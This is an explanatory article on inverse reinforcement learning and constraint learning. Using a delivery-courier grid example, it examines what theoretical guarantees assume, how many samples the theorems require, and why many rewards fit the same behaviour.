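# How much theoretical guarantees in inverse reinforcement learning and constraint learning say about real deployments

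## What inverse learning is and what its guarantees promise

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a person's behaviour to infer what they want. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a numerical score, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would account for it. Constraint learning is a related method that looks for the limits a person respects while pursuing a goal, such as the distance a driver keeps from the car in front. Both exist because rewards and limits are hard to write down. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as examples of things people do easily but would struggle to score with a formula.

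In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which cost functions would make a given control rule optimal, and worked out the answer for a class of linear systems with quadratic costs. Economists reached the problem separately. In 1987 John Rust extended models that infer tastes from single choices to sequences of choices. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defines the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the economics and computer science literatures and shows that their mathematics is closely related.

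Theorists have since proved that, under certain assumptions, various inverse learning algorithms converge or reach a stated accuracy after a stated number of observations. Whether those assumptions hold for a particular robot on a particular street is a separate, mostly empirical question.

### A courier on a grid

In a simple example, a delivery robot watches a human courier carry parcels from a depot to a customer's door across a yard five squares wide and three deep. The depot is at the left end of the middle row, the door is at the right end, and a patch of lawn fills the square halfway between them. The straight route crosses the lawn and takes four moves, but the courier always walks around the lawn, which takes six.

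Researchers describe such a setting as a Markov decision process, "Markov" meaning that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. The ingredients, in the form that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use, are these:

- A state s is a situation, here the square the courier stands on.
- An action a is a choice open to the courier: a step north, south, east or west.
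- The dynamics are the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to each possible next state. In dry weather a step east always lands one square east; on ice it might do so nine times in ten.
- The reward function R gives a number for each step. Say it is −1 for every move until the parcel arrives, with a further penalty g for stepping on the lawn.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts: a reward t moves ahead weighs γᵗ times as much as one now.
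- A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9 and dry weather, the straight route scores −3.44 − 0.9g and the detour −4.69. The detour is therefore better whenever g exceeds γ³ + γ⁴, or about 1.39. A courier with g = 1.5 and one with g = 100 both take the detour, so the robot cannot tell them apart by watching.

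The constrained version adds a cost c for each state and action, and a budget b. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the demonstrator as maximising expected discounted reward while keeping expected discounted cost at or below b. If a step onto the lawn costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a budget of zero forbids the lawn outright, which is a hard constraint. A budget of 0.1 is a soft constraint. It limits only the average, so a courier could take the straight route across the lawn on about one trip in nine. Soft constraints permit high-cost events as long as they are rare enough, which matters if the cost stands for something like a collision.

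### How a reward becomes behaviour

To infer a reward from behaviour, a learner needs a rule that connects the two. Skalse and Abate call this rule a behavioural model, which is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The learner inverts this function to infer the reward from the policy. Skalse and Abate identify three behavioural models as the most common, and all three rely on some version of Q(s,a), the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and behaving as well as possible afterwards.

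An optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q, so a courier with g above 1.39 would never take even one step onto the grass.

Boltzmann-rationality allows for slips, and makes them less likely the more they cost:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′)), where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s.

The parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. If g = 3 and the courier is on the square just west of the lawn, crossing the lawn is worth −5.71 and stepping round it is worth −4.10. The model predicts that the courier will step onto the lawn on about 8% of visits to that square with β = 1, and on about one visit in 6,400 with β = 5.

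Maximum causal entropy describes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

Here H is entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its choices evenly, and α sets the size of the bonus. The solution again has an exponential form, π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α), but Q is different. The Boltzmann courier's Q-values are calculated as if every move after the current one will be optimal, while Q_soft in the maximum causal entropy model accounts for later moves being random too.

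The same exponential formula can fit quite different explanations of a person's behavior. Gleave and Toyer treat the entropy term as a way to model poor actions as random mistakes. In Rust's economic version, the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Each choice is optimal given momentary preferences that the demonstrator feels and the observer cannot see. If those preferences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the choice probabilities are the same. So a courier's step onto the lawn may be a lapse or a sensible way round a puddle that the robot's camera missed. The formula does not distinguish the two, but a robot meant to improve on the courier should ignore the lapse and learn from the detour.

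### Copying, recovering wants, recovering limits

The robot's designers might be after any of three things, and each asks something different of a guarantee.

They may only want the robot to do the job as well as the courier does. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the robot doesn't need to know the reward to do this. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but it outputs a policy that performs close to the expert's as measured by that unknown reward. Gleave and Toyer explain why this can work when the true reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, R = θ·φ(s,a), with unknown weights θ. A policy's expected reward is then the dot product of θ and the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature. If the robot's feature expectations equal the courier's, the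 two have the same expected reward whatever θ is. In the yard, the features are moves made and lawn squares entered. If the robot makes six moves and enters no lawn, as the courier does, it gets the same reward as the courier whether g is 1.5 or 100.

Copying is no longer enough when the yard changes. Suppose builders fence off the squares directly above and below the lawn, so that the only way to the door is across the grass. Pacing about the depot for ever loses 10 points after discounting. Crossing loses 4.8 points if g = 1.5, and 93 if g = 100. Only the courier with g = 1.5 would cross, and the robot can't tell from the earlier trips whether that is the courier it has been watching. The designers need what Skalse and Abate call preference elicitation, where the inferred reward has to match what the person wants. Economists need the same thing when they predict how people would respond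 to a tax that nobody has tried.

The designers may instead want to learn the rules. Liu and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which alternates between planning and inferring. The robot takes the reward as given (−1 per move, no lawn penalty) and plans the straight route. The courier does not go that way, so the robot marks the lawn as forbidden and plans again, stopping once its routes match the courier's. Algorithms of this type generally assume that the reward is known, because many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same demonstrations. A learned rule can lead to very different behavior from a learned preference. From the same six moves, one robot can learn a 1.5-point penalty for the lawn and another can learn that the lawn is forbidden. In the fenced yard, the first walks across the lawn and the second stays at the depot.

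### The form of a guarantee

Most of the theorems about accuracy fit one template: if assumptions A hold, then after n samples the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide an exact instance. What they set out to learn is the feasible reward set, meaning every reward function under which the demonstrator's policy would be optimal. They call an algorithm (ε, δ)-PAC, for "probably approximately correct", if

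P( distance(true set, estimated set) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The assumptions A include finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of moves, rewards between −1 and 1, and an optimal demonstrator. They also include a "generative model", which lets the learner query the environment and the expert in any state. In the yard, the robot could put the courier on any square, including the lawn, at any stage of the trip and find out where the courier would step next, though few people would agree to this as part of their job.

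The unit of n differs between papers. For Metelli and colleagues, one sample is one such query, which returns a next state and an expert action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) counts complete demonstrations. Two theorems with the same n can therefore require very different amounts of expert data.

A guarantee also has to specify how error is measured. Metelli and colleagues take each reward function in either set, find its nearest neighbour in the other, and record the largest gap. An error of ε in the reward can then cause an error in the learned policy's performance that grows in proportion to the length of the task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound both a divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learner's, which is relevant to copying behaviour, and a weighted squared error in the reward's parameters, which is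 relevant to recovering what the demonstrator wants. For rewards that are linear in known features, both errors shrink in proportion to 1/n.

δ covers only the chance of drawing an unlucky sample from a process that satisfies A. It does not include the chance that A is false. If an engineer has a theorem with δ = 0.01 and is 60% sure that its assumptions hold on site, the theorem alone supports about 59% confidence in the error bound, and any higher confidence needs other evidence.

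Some results called guarantees don't fit the template because they concern only the computation. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) analyses an algorithm that alternates between updating a policy and a reward estimate, and proves that both converge. "Finite-time" refers to rounds of updating. Given only three recorded trips, the algorithm can still converge to a reward that fits them, but convergence doesn't show that the reward fits any other trips.

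Other results assume unlimited data. Skalse and Abate study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the learner observes the demonstrator's whole policy rather than a sample from it. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, and the learner has the right model, the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. If the learner has the wrong model, more demonstrations will not remove any error that remains.

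Results that hold for unlimited data may not hold for a finite sample. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare two standard ways of fitting a reward, maximum likelihood and a min-max formulation, and prove that they agree given unlimited data. On a finite sample, the two are guaranteed to agree when the dynamics are deterministic. Otherwise, randomness in the transitions leaves a residual that averages to zero over the true distribution but not over the sample. For example, a few slips recorded on an icy day would be enough to make the two estimates differ.

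A deployed robot can have all of these errors at once: a computation that stopped early, too few trips to learn from, and a wrong model of the courier. A theorem that bounds one of these errors does not bound the others.

### The assumptions that carry the weight

Four assumptions recur across this literature, though hardly any theorem needs all of them in their strictest form.

The guarantees assume that the demonstrator is optimal, or departs from optimality in exactly the way the model specifies. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), which presents an algorithm for learning rewards from a fixed set of records, is a typical recent case. It assumes that the demonstrator follows a Boltzmann policy and that the demonstrations are informative enough to determine the reward parameters uniquely, up to symmetry. From these assumptions it derives that the demonstrator's action is the best available in every state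 visited. A demonstrator who takes different actions in the same state can satisfy this only if those actions tie for best.

One condition, known as realizability, is that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a problem well-specified when some reward in the learner's class would reproduce the demonstrator's distribution of trajectories exactly, and misspecified otherwise. If the courier is avoiding a dog that sleeps beside the lawn, but the robot's features count only moves and grass, the true reward is missing from the class. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 1/n rate still holds under misspecification, but it then applies to the gap to the best reward in the class, and the bound doesn't limit how poor that reward may be.

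The guarantees assume that the learner knows the dynamics and the discount factor, or can estimate them. The discount factor matters even in a yard this small. If the robot assumes γ = 0.5 when the courier's is 0.9, it concludes from the detour only that g exceeds 0.19. The learner also assumes that the demonstrator's beliefs about what actions lead to match the real probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption and add that methods which never estimate the dynamics still make it implicitly. If the courier walks round the grass in the mistaken belief that it is a bog, the robot will infer that the courier dislikes grass.

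One assumption is that the data cover the states and actions that matter. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proves that a learner with a fixed set of records cannot learn the feasible reward set, as usually defined, unless the policy that produced the records covers every state and action at every stage. The courier never steps on the lawn, so no delivery log contains that step. Metelli and colleagues meet the requirement through their generative model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not need uniform coverage, but they use a weaker measure of error, which weights errors in the reward parameters by how strongly each direction affects the fit to the demonstrator's behaviour. Errors in directions that the behaviour leaves undetermined therefore do not count towards the bound, although they could matter a good deal once the builders put up their fence.

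## How many samples the theorems ask for

The number of samples depends mostly on what the learner is trying to recover. Matching the courier's performance takes a moderate number of demonstrations, and that number does not depend on the size of the yard. Recovering every reward function that fits the courier's behaviour can take billions of observations even in a small environment, and most of those are needed to learn about the environment rather than the courier.

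### Matching a demonstrator's performance

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 guarantee covers copying. Their learner has complete demonstrations, k known features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a way to find the best policy for any candidate reward, so in practice it knows the dynamics or has a simulator. All it estimates from the demonstrations is the demonstrator's feature expectations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true value, then gives a number of demonstrations m that suffices for the learned policy to come within ε of the demonstrator's expected total reward, with probability at least 1 − δ:

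m ≥ 2k / (ε²(1 − γ)²) · log(2k/δ).

This holds for every true reward that is a weighted sum of the features, provided the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The formula depends on the number of features, which is two for the courier's yard, and not on the number of squares. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible total, it gives about 1,750 trips.

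If a courier takes the same route every day, a single trip reveals their feature expectations exactly. The inequality gives a much larger number because it also has to cover couriers whose trips vary as much as possible.

### Recovering every reward that fits

Metelli and colleagues set a harder target, the whole feasible reward set. They prove that, even when the learner is free to choose which states to query, no algorithm can reach this target on every problem with fewer than the order of

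H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S)

queries, where H is the number of moves in the task (the horizon), S the number of states and A the number of actions. They also prove that a simple strategy, which queries every combination of state, action and stage equally often, needs no more than this apart from logarithmic factors.

With H = 10, S = 100, A = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 1,000 × 100 × 4 / 0.01, or 40 million, and the bracket is about 3 + 100. The product is about 4.1 billion queries, roughly a million for each of the 4,000 combinations. At one query a second, they would take about 130 years. Raising the confidence level by cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.000001 adds only about a tenth to the total.

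The formula leaves out the paper's constants. With them included, the upper bound for this example is about 346 billion queries. The lower bound applies only if H is at least 12 and δ is at most 1/32. At H = 12 and δ = 0.03, the hardest problems need between 1.5 million and 620 billion queries, according to the theorems. The two bounds grow in the same way but differ by a factor of about 400,000.

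The number of states enters the formula twice. One factor of S counts the states to query, and the other comes from estimating where each action leads. An action in this example can lead to any of 100 next states, so its probabilities contain 99 free numbers. The learner has to estimate the entire distribution because a guarantee for the whole feasible set must hold for every way of scoring the next states, including the one most affected by errors in the estimated probabilities. With a single way of scoring them, it would need only the average score after each action, and an average does not get harder to estimate as the number of possible outcomes grows. For the lower bound, Metelli and colleagues construct problems in which each action shifts the next-state probabilities slightly up or down in some pattern. The learner has to distinguish between these patterns, and their number grows exponentially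 with S.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, reach the same conclusion using a learner that judges how well a candidate reward fits the demonstrations. Judging one candidate takes on the order of H³SA/ε² · log(1/δ) episodes of exploration, or about 120 million in the example. If the learner must be ready to judge any reward, the extra factor of S returns and the number rises to 4.1 billion.

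The S² does not apply to a learner that already knows the dynamics. Metelli and colleagues' error bound has one part for mistakes about where actions lead and another for mistakes about which actions the demonstrator ever takes. Knowing the dynamics removes the first part. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state at a given stage, one query there removes the remaining error, and 1,000 queries recover the feasible set exactly. If the demonstrator mixes actions and takes each one it uses at least 10% of the time, 108 queries per state and stage are enough, or 108,000 in all. In the main theorem, the learner knows the demonstrator's policy from the start, so it uses all four billion queries to learn the dynamics.

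The guarantee also depends on letting the reward vary freely with state, action and stage. Many practical methods use rewards that depend on the state alone, and Metelli and colleagues show that the feasible set can then jump when the estimated dynamics change slightly. If the courier picks a path that leads to dry ground 50.1% of the time over one that does so 50% of the time, a learner that estimates the 50.1% as 49.9% will conclude that the courier prefers puddles. In their similar example, the error in the feasible set is at least 1, on a reward scale from −1 to 1, however small the error in the dynamics.

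### Learning from a log

Most projects have only a log of past behaviour. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) analyses learning from a log in which some policy, perhaps the expert's own, chose the actions. For every recorded state, the log also contains either the expert's choice or a yes-or-no mark for whether the expert would ever take the recorded action. The learner estimates a formula that generates all the feasible rewards, and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the log has few records. With high probability, the estimated reward then never exceeds the true one, which keeps a planner from heading for states that look good only because the log has little data on them.

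The table compares the main results. It omits constants, and it omits logarithmic factors except in the rows for Abbeel and Ng and for Metelli and colleagues.

| Result | What the learner estimates | Source of the data | Error bounded | Order of the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | A policy as good as the demonstrator's | Complete demonstrations, with known dynamics | Loss in expected total reward | k/(ε²(1 − γ)²) · log(k/δ) demonstrations |
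| Metelli and colleagues | The feasible reward set | Queries to any state, action and stage | Largest gap in any reward value | H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S) queries |
| Zhao and colleagues, fixed log | A formula for all feasible rewards | Recorded episodes with expert labels | Gap in expected future reward, averaged over the states one chosen policy visits | H⁴S²C*/ε² episodes |
| Zhao and colleagues, live exploration | A formula for all feasible rewards | The learner's own episodes with expert labels | The same gap, for every policy | H⁴S²A/ε² episodes |
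| *Offline Inverse RL* | An inner and an outer limit on the feasible set | One log from the expert and one from a more exploratory policy | Reward gap, averaged over logged steps and worst-case elsewhere | At most H⁴S²A/ε² exploratory episodes, plus enough to see the rarest logged step |

C* is the concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the log covers the policy that the designers want to evaluate. Zhao and colleagues require

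(1/HS) Σ d_eval(s,a) / d_log(s,a) ≤ C*,

where the sum runs over all stages, states and actions, and d is the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at that stage. Suppose the designers want to evaluate a robot that always crosses the lawn, and the courier in the log crossed it on one trip in 100. The ratio for that step is 100. At one trip in 1,000 it is 1,000, and the required log grows as the average of these ratios does. If the courier never crossed, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for that robot.

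The best case is a log of the expert's own trips, used to evaluate the expert's policy. C* can then be 1, and Zhao and colleagues also remove a factor of H, but the formula still gives about a billion recorded trips in the running example. Their general lower bound for fixed logs, H²SC*·min(S,A)/ε², gives only 4 million when C* is 1. Their upper and lower bounds agree, apart from powers of H and logarithms, only when there are at least as many actions as states, which is rare in practice.

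An engineer usually cannot calculate C*. Each ratio's numerator depends on the dynamics and the policy under evaluation, and the policy of most interest, the best one under the true reward, is not yet known. The denominator depends on the true probabilities behind the log, and estimates from the log are poorest where those probabilities are smallest and the ratios therefore largest. If 1,000 trips include no step onto the lawn, the chance of such a step may be one in 2,000, which makes the coefficient large but finite, or zero, which leaves no guarantee.

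*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives a simpler bound on how many demonstrated trips are needed for every state the expert visits to appear at least once. If there are M such states and the rarest appears in a share p of trips, log(M/δ)/p trips are enough with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 states, a rarest state seen once in 1,000 trips and δ = 0.05, that is about 7,600 trips. This bound has a similar unknown, because we can't estimate p from the log if the rarest state is missing from it.

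*Offline Inverse RL* handles the parts of the environment missing from the data by using two sets of rewards instead of a single answer. The inner set contains the rewards that fit the expert whatever happens in those parts, and the outer set contains those that fit under at least one possibility. The true feasible set lies between them, and the paper proves that no method can narrow the gap using the same data. A designer who proposes a reward can therefore learn that it fits, that it does not fit, or that the data is insufficient to tell.

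If the log contains only trips by an expert who never varies, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. Take a driver who pays a toll to use a faster road. The log has no data on where the free road leads, so the learner cannot establish that the driver accepted the toll for a quicker trip. The inner set therefore contains only rewards that make paying the toll at least as good in itself as not paying. *Offline Inverse RL* acknowledges that this brings the method close to simply copying the expert's behaviour. The restriction goes away once the free road's destination is known and differs from the toll road's.

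Live exploration avoids the problem of the unvisited lawn, because the learner can walk there and ask what the expert would do. Zhao and colleagues show that A then replaces C*. But their proof covers only errors below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ in the running example. At that accuracy, the formula gives around 7 × 10⁵⁷ episodes. The algorithm may well work with far fewer episodes, but the theorem doesn't show this.

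### Reducing the dependence on the number of states

A bound that grows with S² is of little use for a problem such as route planning in Google Maps, where the road network has hundreds of millions of states. Theorists have tried to replace S with a measure of the problem's actual complexity.

Lazzati and colleagues start with linear Markov decision processes, in which d known features determine both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. They prove that learning the feasible set still takes a number of expert samples proportional to the number of states, S. This dependence on S disappears if the learner already knows the expert's policy, so it comes from having to learn what the expert does in each state.

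They then change the target to a score for each candidate reward, which their algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates. The score is the most that any policy could earn under that reward, minus what the expert earns under it. A score of zero means that the reward is feasible. Estimating the scores in a linear problem takes on the order of H³d/ε² · log(1/δ) demonstrations and H⁵d/ε² · (d + log(1/δ)) episodes of exploration. With 20 features and the other numbers as before, that is 6 million demonstrations and 4.6 billion episodes, whether there are 100 states or infinitely many. This doesn't reduce exploration at 100 states, but at 10,000 states, exploration without the linear structure would take 40 trillion episodes.

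Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the score with an expert who likes muffins (+1), likes cake almost as much (+0.99) and hates vegetable soup (−1). She always eats the muffin. A candidate reward that puts cake slightly ahead of the muffin scores 0.01, which seems right because that reward is nearly correct. But a candidate that gives the muffin +0.99, the cake −1 and the soup +1 also scores 0.01. The expert never chose between cake and soup, so her behaviour doesn't show which she prefers. If the muffins ran out, a robot using the second reward would serve her soup. The exact feasible set also leaves the ranking of cake and soup open, so the problem doesn't come from switching to a target that needs fewer samples, but removing the dependence on S doesn't solve it either. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) sorts the theory of sample-efficient IRL by whether it targets the feasible set.

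Lazzati and colleagues call the linear assumption too strong to apply consistently in real-world applications, and they did not test their algorithm empirically.

Robots and cars have continuous positions and speeds, so S is infinite. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) covers a single continuous variable. It represents the transition probabilities as a sum of smooth waves or polynomials and keeps a k-by-k table of coefficients. On the order of k² log(k/δ) samples then suffice to find one reward under which the expert's policy is strictly optimal. The result assumes that the learner knows that policy exactly and can sample transitions from any state. A small k is enough for smooth dynamics, but abrupt ones, such as a wheel losing its grip, would need a large k.

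The number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of variables. Seven robot joints with ten possible values each have ten million combinations, and Dexter and colleagues think it unlikely that any method avoids exponential growth in general. They avoid this growth by assuming that the variables fall into small groups that evolve independently, so the learner can solve each group separately and add up the rewards. They say it is unclear how limiting this assumption is outside human motor control. It would describe traffic poorly, because each car's movements depend on the cars around it.

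The 2026 result from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour depends on d, the number of reward features, rather than on the number of states S, and it allows continuous states and actions in any number of dimensions. Earlier analyses gave rates of 1/√n for the gap between the learned reward and the best one in the class, so halving the gap took four times as many demonstrations. The new rate is 1/n, so halving it takes twice as many. They also prove that no estimator can improve on the 1/n rate for the squared parameter error when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct.

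The sample count is low partly because it covers only demonstrations. The learner can already work out the best achievable value for any reward, whereas Metelli and colleagues' learner uses its billions of queries to gain that kind of knowledge. The fast rate also begins only after a minimum number of demonstrations, which rises as the behaviour becomes less informative about some feature. In the yard on a dry day, the information about the lawn penalty comes from trip-to-trip variation in the number of lawn squares entered. A courier who steps on the grass once in 6,400 trips shows almost no variation, so the minimum would be very large. A second version of the theorem has no minimum but has larger constants.

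### Convergence of the computation

The proof in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* concerns rounds of computation, not samples. It shows that alternating updates of the policy and reward reach a stationary point, where the gradient of the likelihood is zero. If the reward is linear in its features, this point also solves the maximum entropy problem.

Reaching a stationary solution is a much weaker result for a neural network. The likelihood may have many points with zero slope, some of them poor fits, and two runs with different starting weights can end with different rewards. If another network estimates the values that guide the policy, its errors need a separate bound. Convergence also doesn't show that the network can represent the true reward. The evidence that these rewards transfer to new conditions is experimental. In 2022, the method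 outperformed other IRL and imitation methods on simulated robot-control tasks, including versions altered after training.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that even without neural networks, the maximum-likelihood problem is generally nonconvex when the dynamics are random, so a search may stop at a solution that is not the best. The min-max formulation stays convex in the reward but may need more demonstrations for the same accuracy. They leave open whether any algorithm can be both computationally practical and statistically optimal in this setting, even for small problems with finitely many states.

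### Using a worst-case rate

Worst-case rates are useful for comparing algorithms on the same task. Uniform querying already matches Metelli and colleagues' lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so no other query schedule can do much better on the hardest problems, and researchers can look for improvements elsewhere.

The rates also show where effort is useful. In the running example, an accurate simulator cuts the requirement from 4 billion queries to 1,000 for a demonstrator who never varies. Checking one proposed reward instead of all possible rewards reduces the requirement by a factor of about 34. For a fixed log, a few hundred trips that leave the usual route may help more than many thousands that follow it, because trips off the route lower the largest ratios in C*.

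These bounds are seldom a sound basis for choosing a dataset's size. The gap of 400,000 between the upper and lower bounds is reason enough. The lower bounds also come from problems built to be as hard as possible, and a real yard may be far easier. Metelli and colleagues list bounds that adapt to each problem's difficulty as an open question.

The form of the relation a theorem predicts can hold in practice even when the theorem overstates the number of samples needed. Dexter and colleagues tested their algorithms on randomly generated problems and found that estimating the dynamics took fewer samples than the theorem guaranteed. They also found the predicted linear relation between log(1/δ) and n/k², even though the constants they list for that experiment break one of the theorem's conditions. A bound on the transition coefficients is 1.45, when it should be below 0.71. A team planning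 to collect data could take the form of the relation from a theorem and measure its constant on small versions of its own problem.

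## Many rewards fit the same behaviour

More demonstrations reduce sampling error, but they never identify a unique reward. Even if a learner watched a perfect demonstrator for ever and knew the exact probability of every action in every state, a large family of rewards would still fit this behaviour equally well. In a different environment, those rewards may lead to completely different behaviour.

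### Changes to a reward that behaviour does not reveal

Consider a problem with only three places. A courier at a depot can go through a left gate, which leads to the customer's door, or a right gate, which leads to a walled garden. She spends one step at the door or in the garden, and then the trip ends. The discount factor is 0.9. Two different rewards would explain why she goes left:

- The arrival reward gives 10 points for the step at the door and nothing for anything else.
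- The gate reward gives 9 points for going through the left gate and nothing for anything else.

Ten points one step later are worth 9 now, so the left gate is worth 9 and the right gate 0 under both rewards. Under either reward, an optimal courier always goes left, and a courier who maximises causal entropy with α = 3 goes left on about 95% of trips.

Now suppose builders reroute the paths so that the left gate leads to the garden and the right gate leads to the door. A robot that learned the arrival reward goes right and delivers the parcel, but one that learned the gate reward still goes left and takes the parcel into the garden.

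Potential shaping is part of the explanation. It turns a reward R₁ into

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Over a whole trip the added terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. With Φ = 10 at the door and 0 elsewhere, shaping removes the 10 points from the door and gives 9 points for any move that ends there.

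Next-state redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. If the left gate led to the door nine times in ten and to the garden otherwise, the average would be 9 whether the door earned 10 points and the garden 0, or the door 0 and the garden 90. Outcomes that never occur can have any reward. Before the builders came, only the left gate led to the door, so the learner could give the 9 points for using the gate instead of for reaching the door. Redistribution preserves the optimal policies only under the dynamics in which the averages match. Shaping alone would have done no harm, because it preserves them under any dynamics, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999.

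Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. An optimal courier behaves identically whether the door is worth 10 points or 1,000. A Boltzmann-rational courier goes left more consistently when the rewards are scaled up, so a learner can infer the scale from her behaviour, but only if it knows her β.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. It also proves that a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising demonstrator leaves only shaping and redistribution undetermined. This ambiguity is harmless in the original environment because neither transformation changes the ranking of policies there. An optimal demonstrator leaves more undetermined. For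 example, the choices of the expert who always ate the muffin don't show whether the expert prefers cake or soup.

### What an entropy bonus identifies

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that fits a demonstrator who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, a setting known as entropy regularisation. Take any function v that gives each state a number. The reward

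f(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

then produces the observed policy π, where P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′. Every reward that fits has this form, and v is the value of each state under that reward. The policy contains no information about v, so one number per state remains free. In the courier's yard, with 15 squares and 4 actions, a reward consists of 60 numbers. The policy supplies 45 independent ones, three per square, which leaves 15 to choose at will.

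Setting v to zero everywhere gives f = α log π(a|s), which restates how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. Under this reward, the courier has no destination and just likes making her usual moves. The reward fits unlimited data perfectly, but a robot that used it in a new yard would copy her habits without pursuing her goal.

In the 2026 paper that proved the 1/n rate, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions. The reward is then identifiable up to shaping and up to arbitrary changes on states and actions that the demonstrator reaches with probability zero.

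The formula requires every action to have nonzero probability, since log π is undefined at zero. An entropy bonus ensures this, but some other ways of modelling imperfect choice do not. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) illustrates the problem with a single choice between two actions, one worth 2 points more than the other. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the demonstrator takes the better action 88% of the time, and the learner can recover the 2-point difference from this frequency. With a quadratic penalty instead, the demonstrator always takes the better action. Any difference of 1 point or more would produce the same behaviour, so the learner cannot recover its exact size.

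A binding constraint has a similar effect even with the entropy bonus. Suppose the two actions are roads, and a rule lets a driver take the better road on at most 75% of trips. Without the rule she would take it on 88% of trips, so with the rule she takes it on 75%. Any preference of 1.10 points or more leads to the same 75%. A learner that ignored the rule would infer a preference of 1.10, which reproduces her driving while the rule is in force. If the rule ended, the learner would still predict 75%, but she would switch to 88%.

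### What a new environment requires

In the same 2023 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward guarantees correct behaviour under all small changes to the dynamics, and under any constraint thresholds, only if it equals the true reward up to one added constant. With entropy regularisation, demonstrations from one environment leave one free number per state. They therefore cannot support this guarantee if there are at least two states and the reward can take any form.

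Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, the largest possible difference. If the dynamics change in even one state, two rewards that both fit the demonstrator's behaviour can differ by the full 1 in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes at all, as long as the choice of action affects where the demonstrator goes next in at least one state.

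A slight change in the dynamics could do this much damage because the result allows rewards of any size. A reward of a million points for going through the right gate and arriving at the door would fit the original courier's behaviour, because the right gate never led to the door. If a new path let the right gate lead to the door on one trip in 1,000, going right would earn 1,000 points on average. The robot would then go right on every trip and nearly always end up in the garden.

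Limiting the size of rewards makes some transfer possible. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove that a reward learned from one demonstrator works approximately under sufficiently similar dynamics. One part of their bound on the loss shrinks as the learned reward fits the demonstrator better. The other part depends on how much the two environments differ and how widely the candidate rewards can vary, and better demonstrations do not reduce it.

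### Ways to narrow the choice

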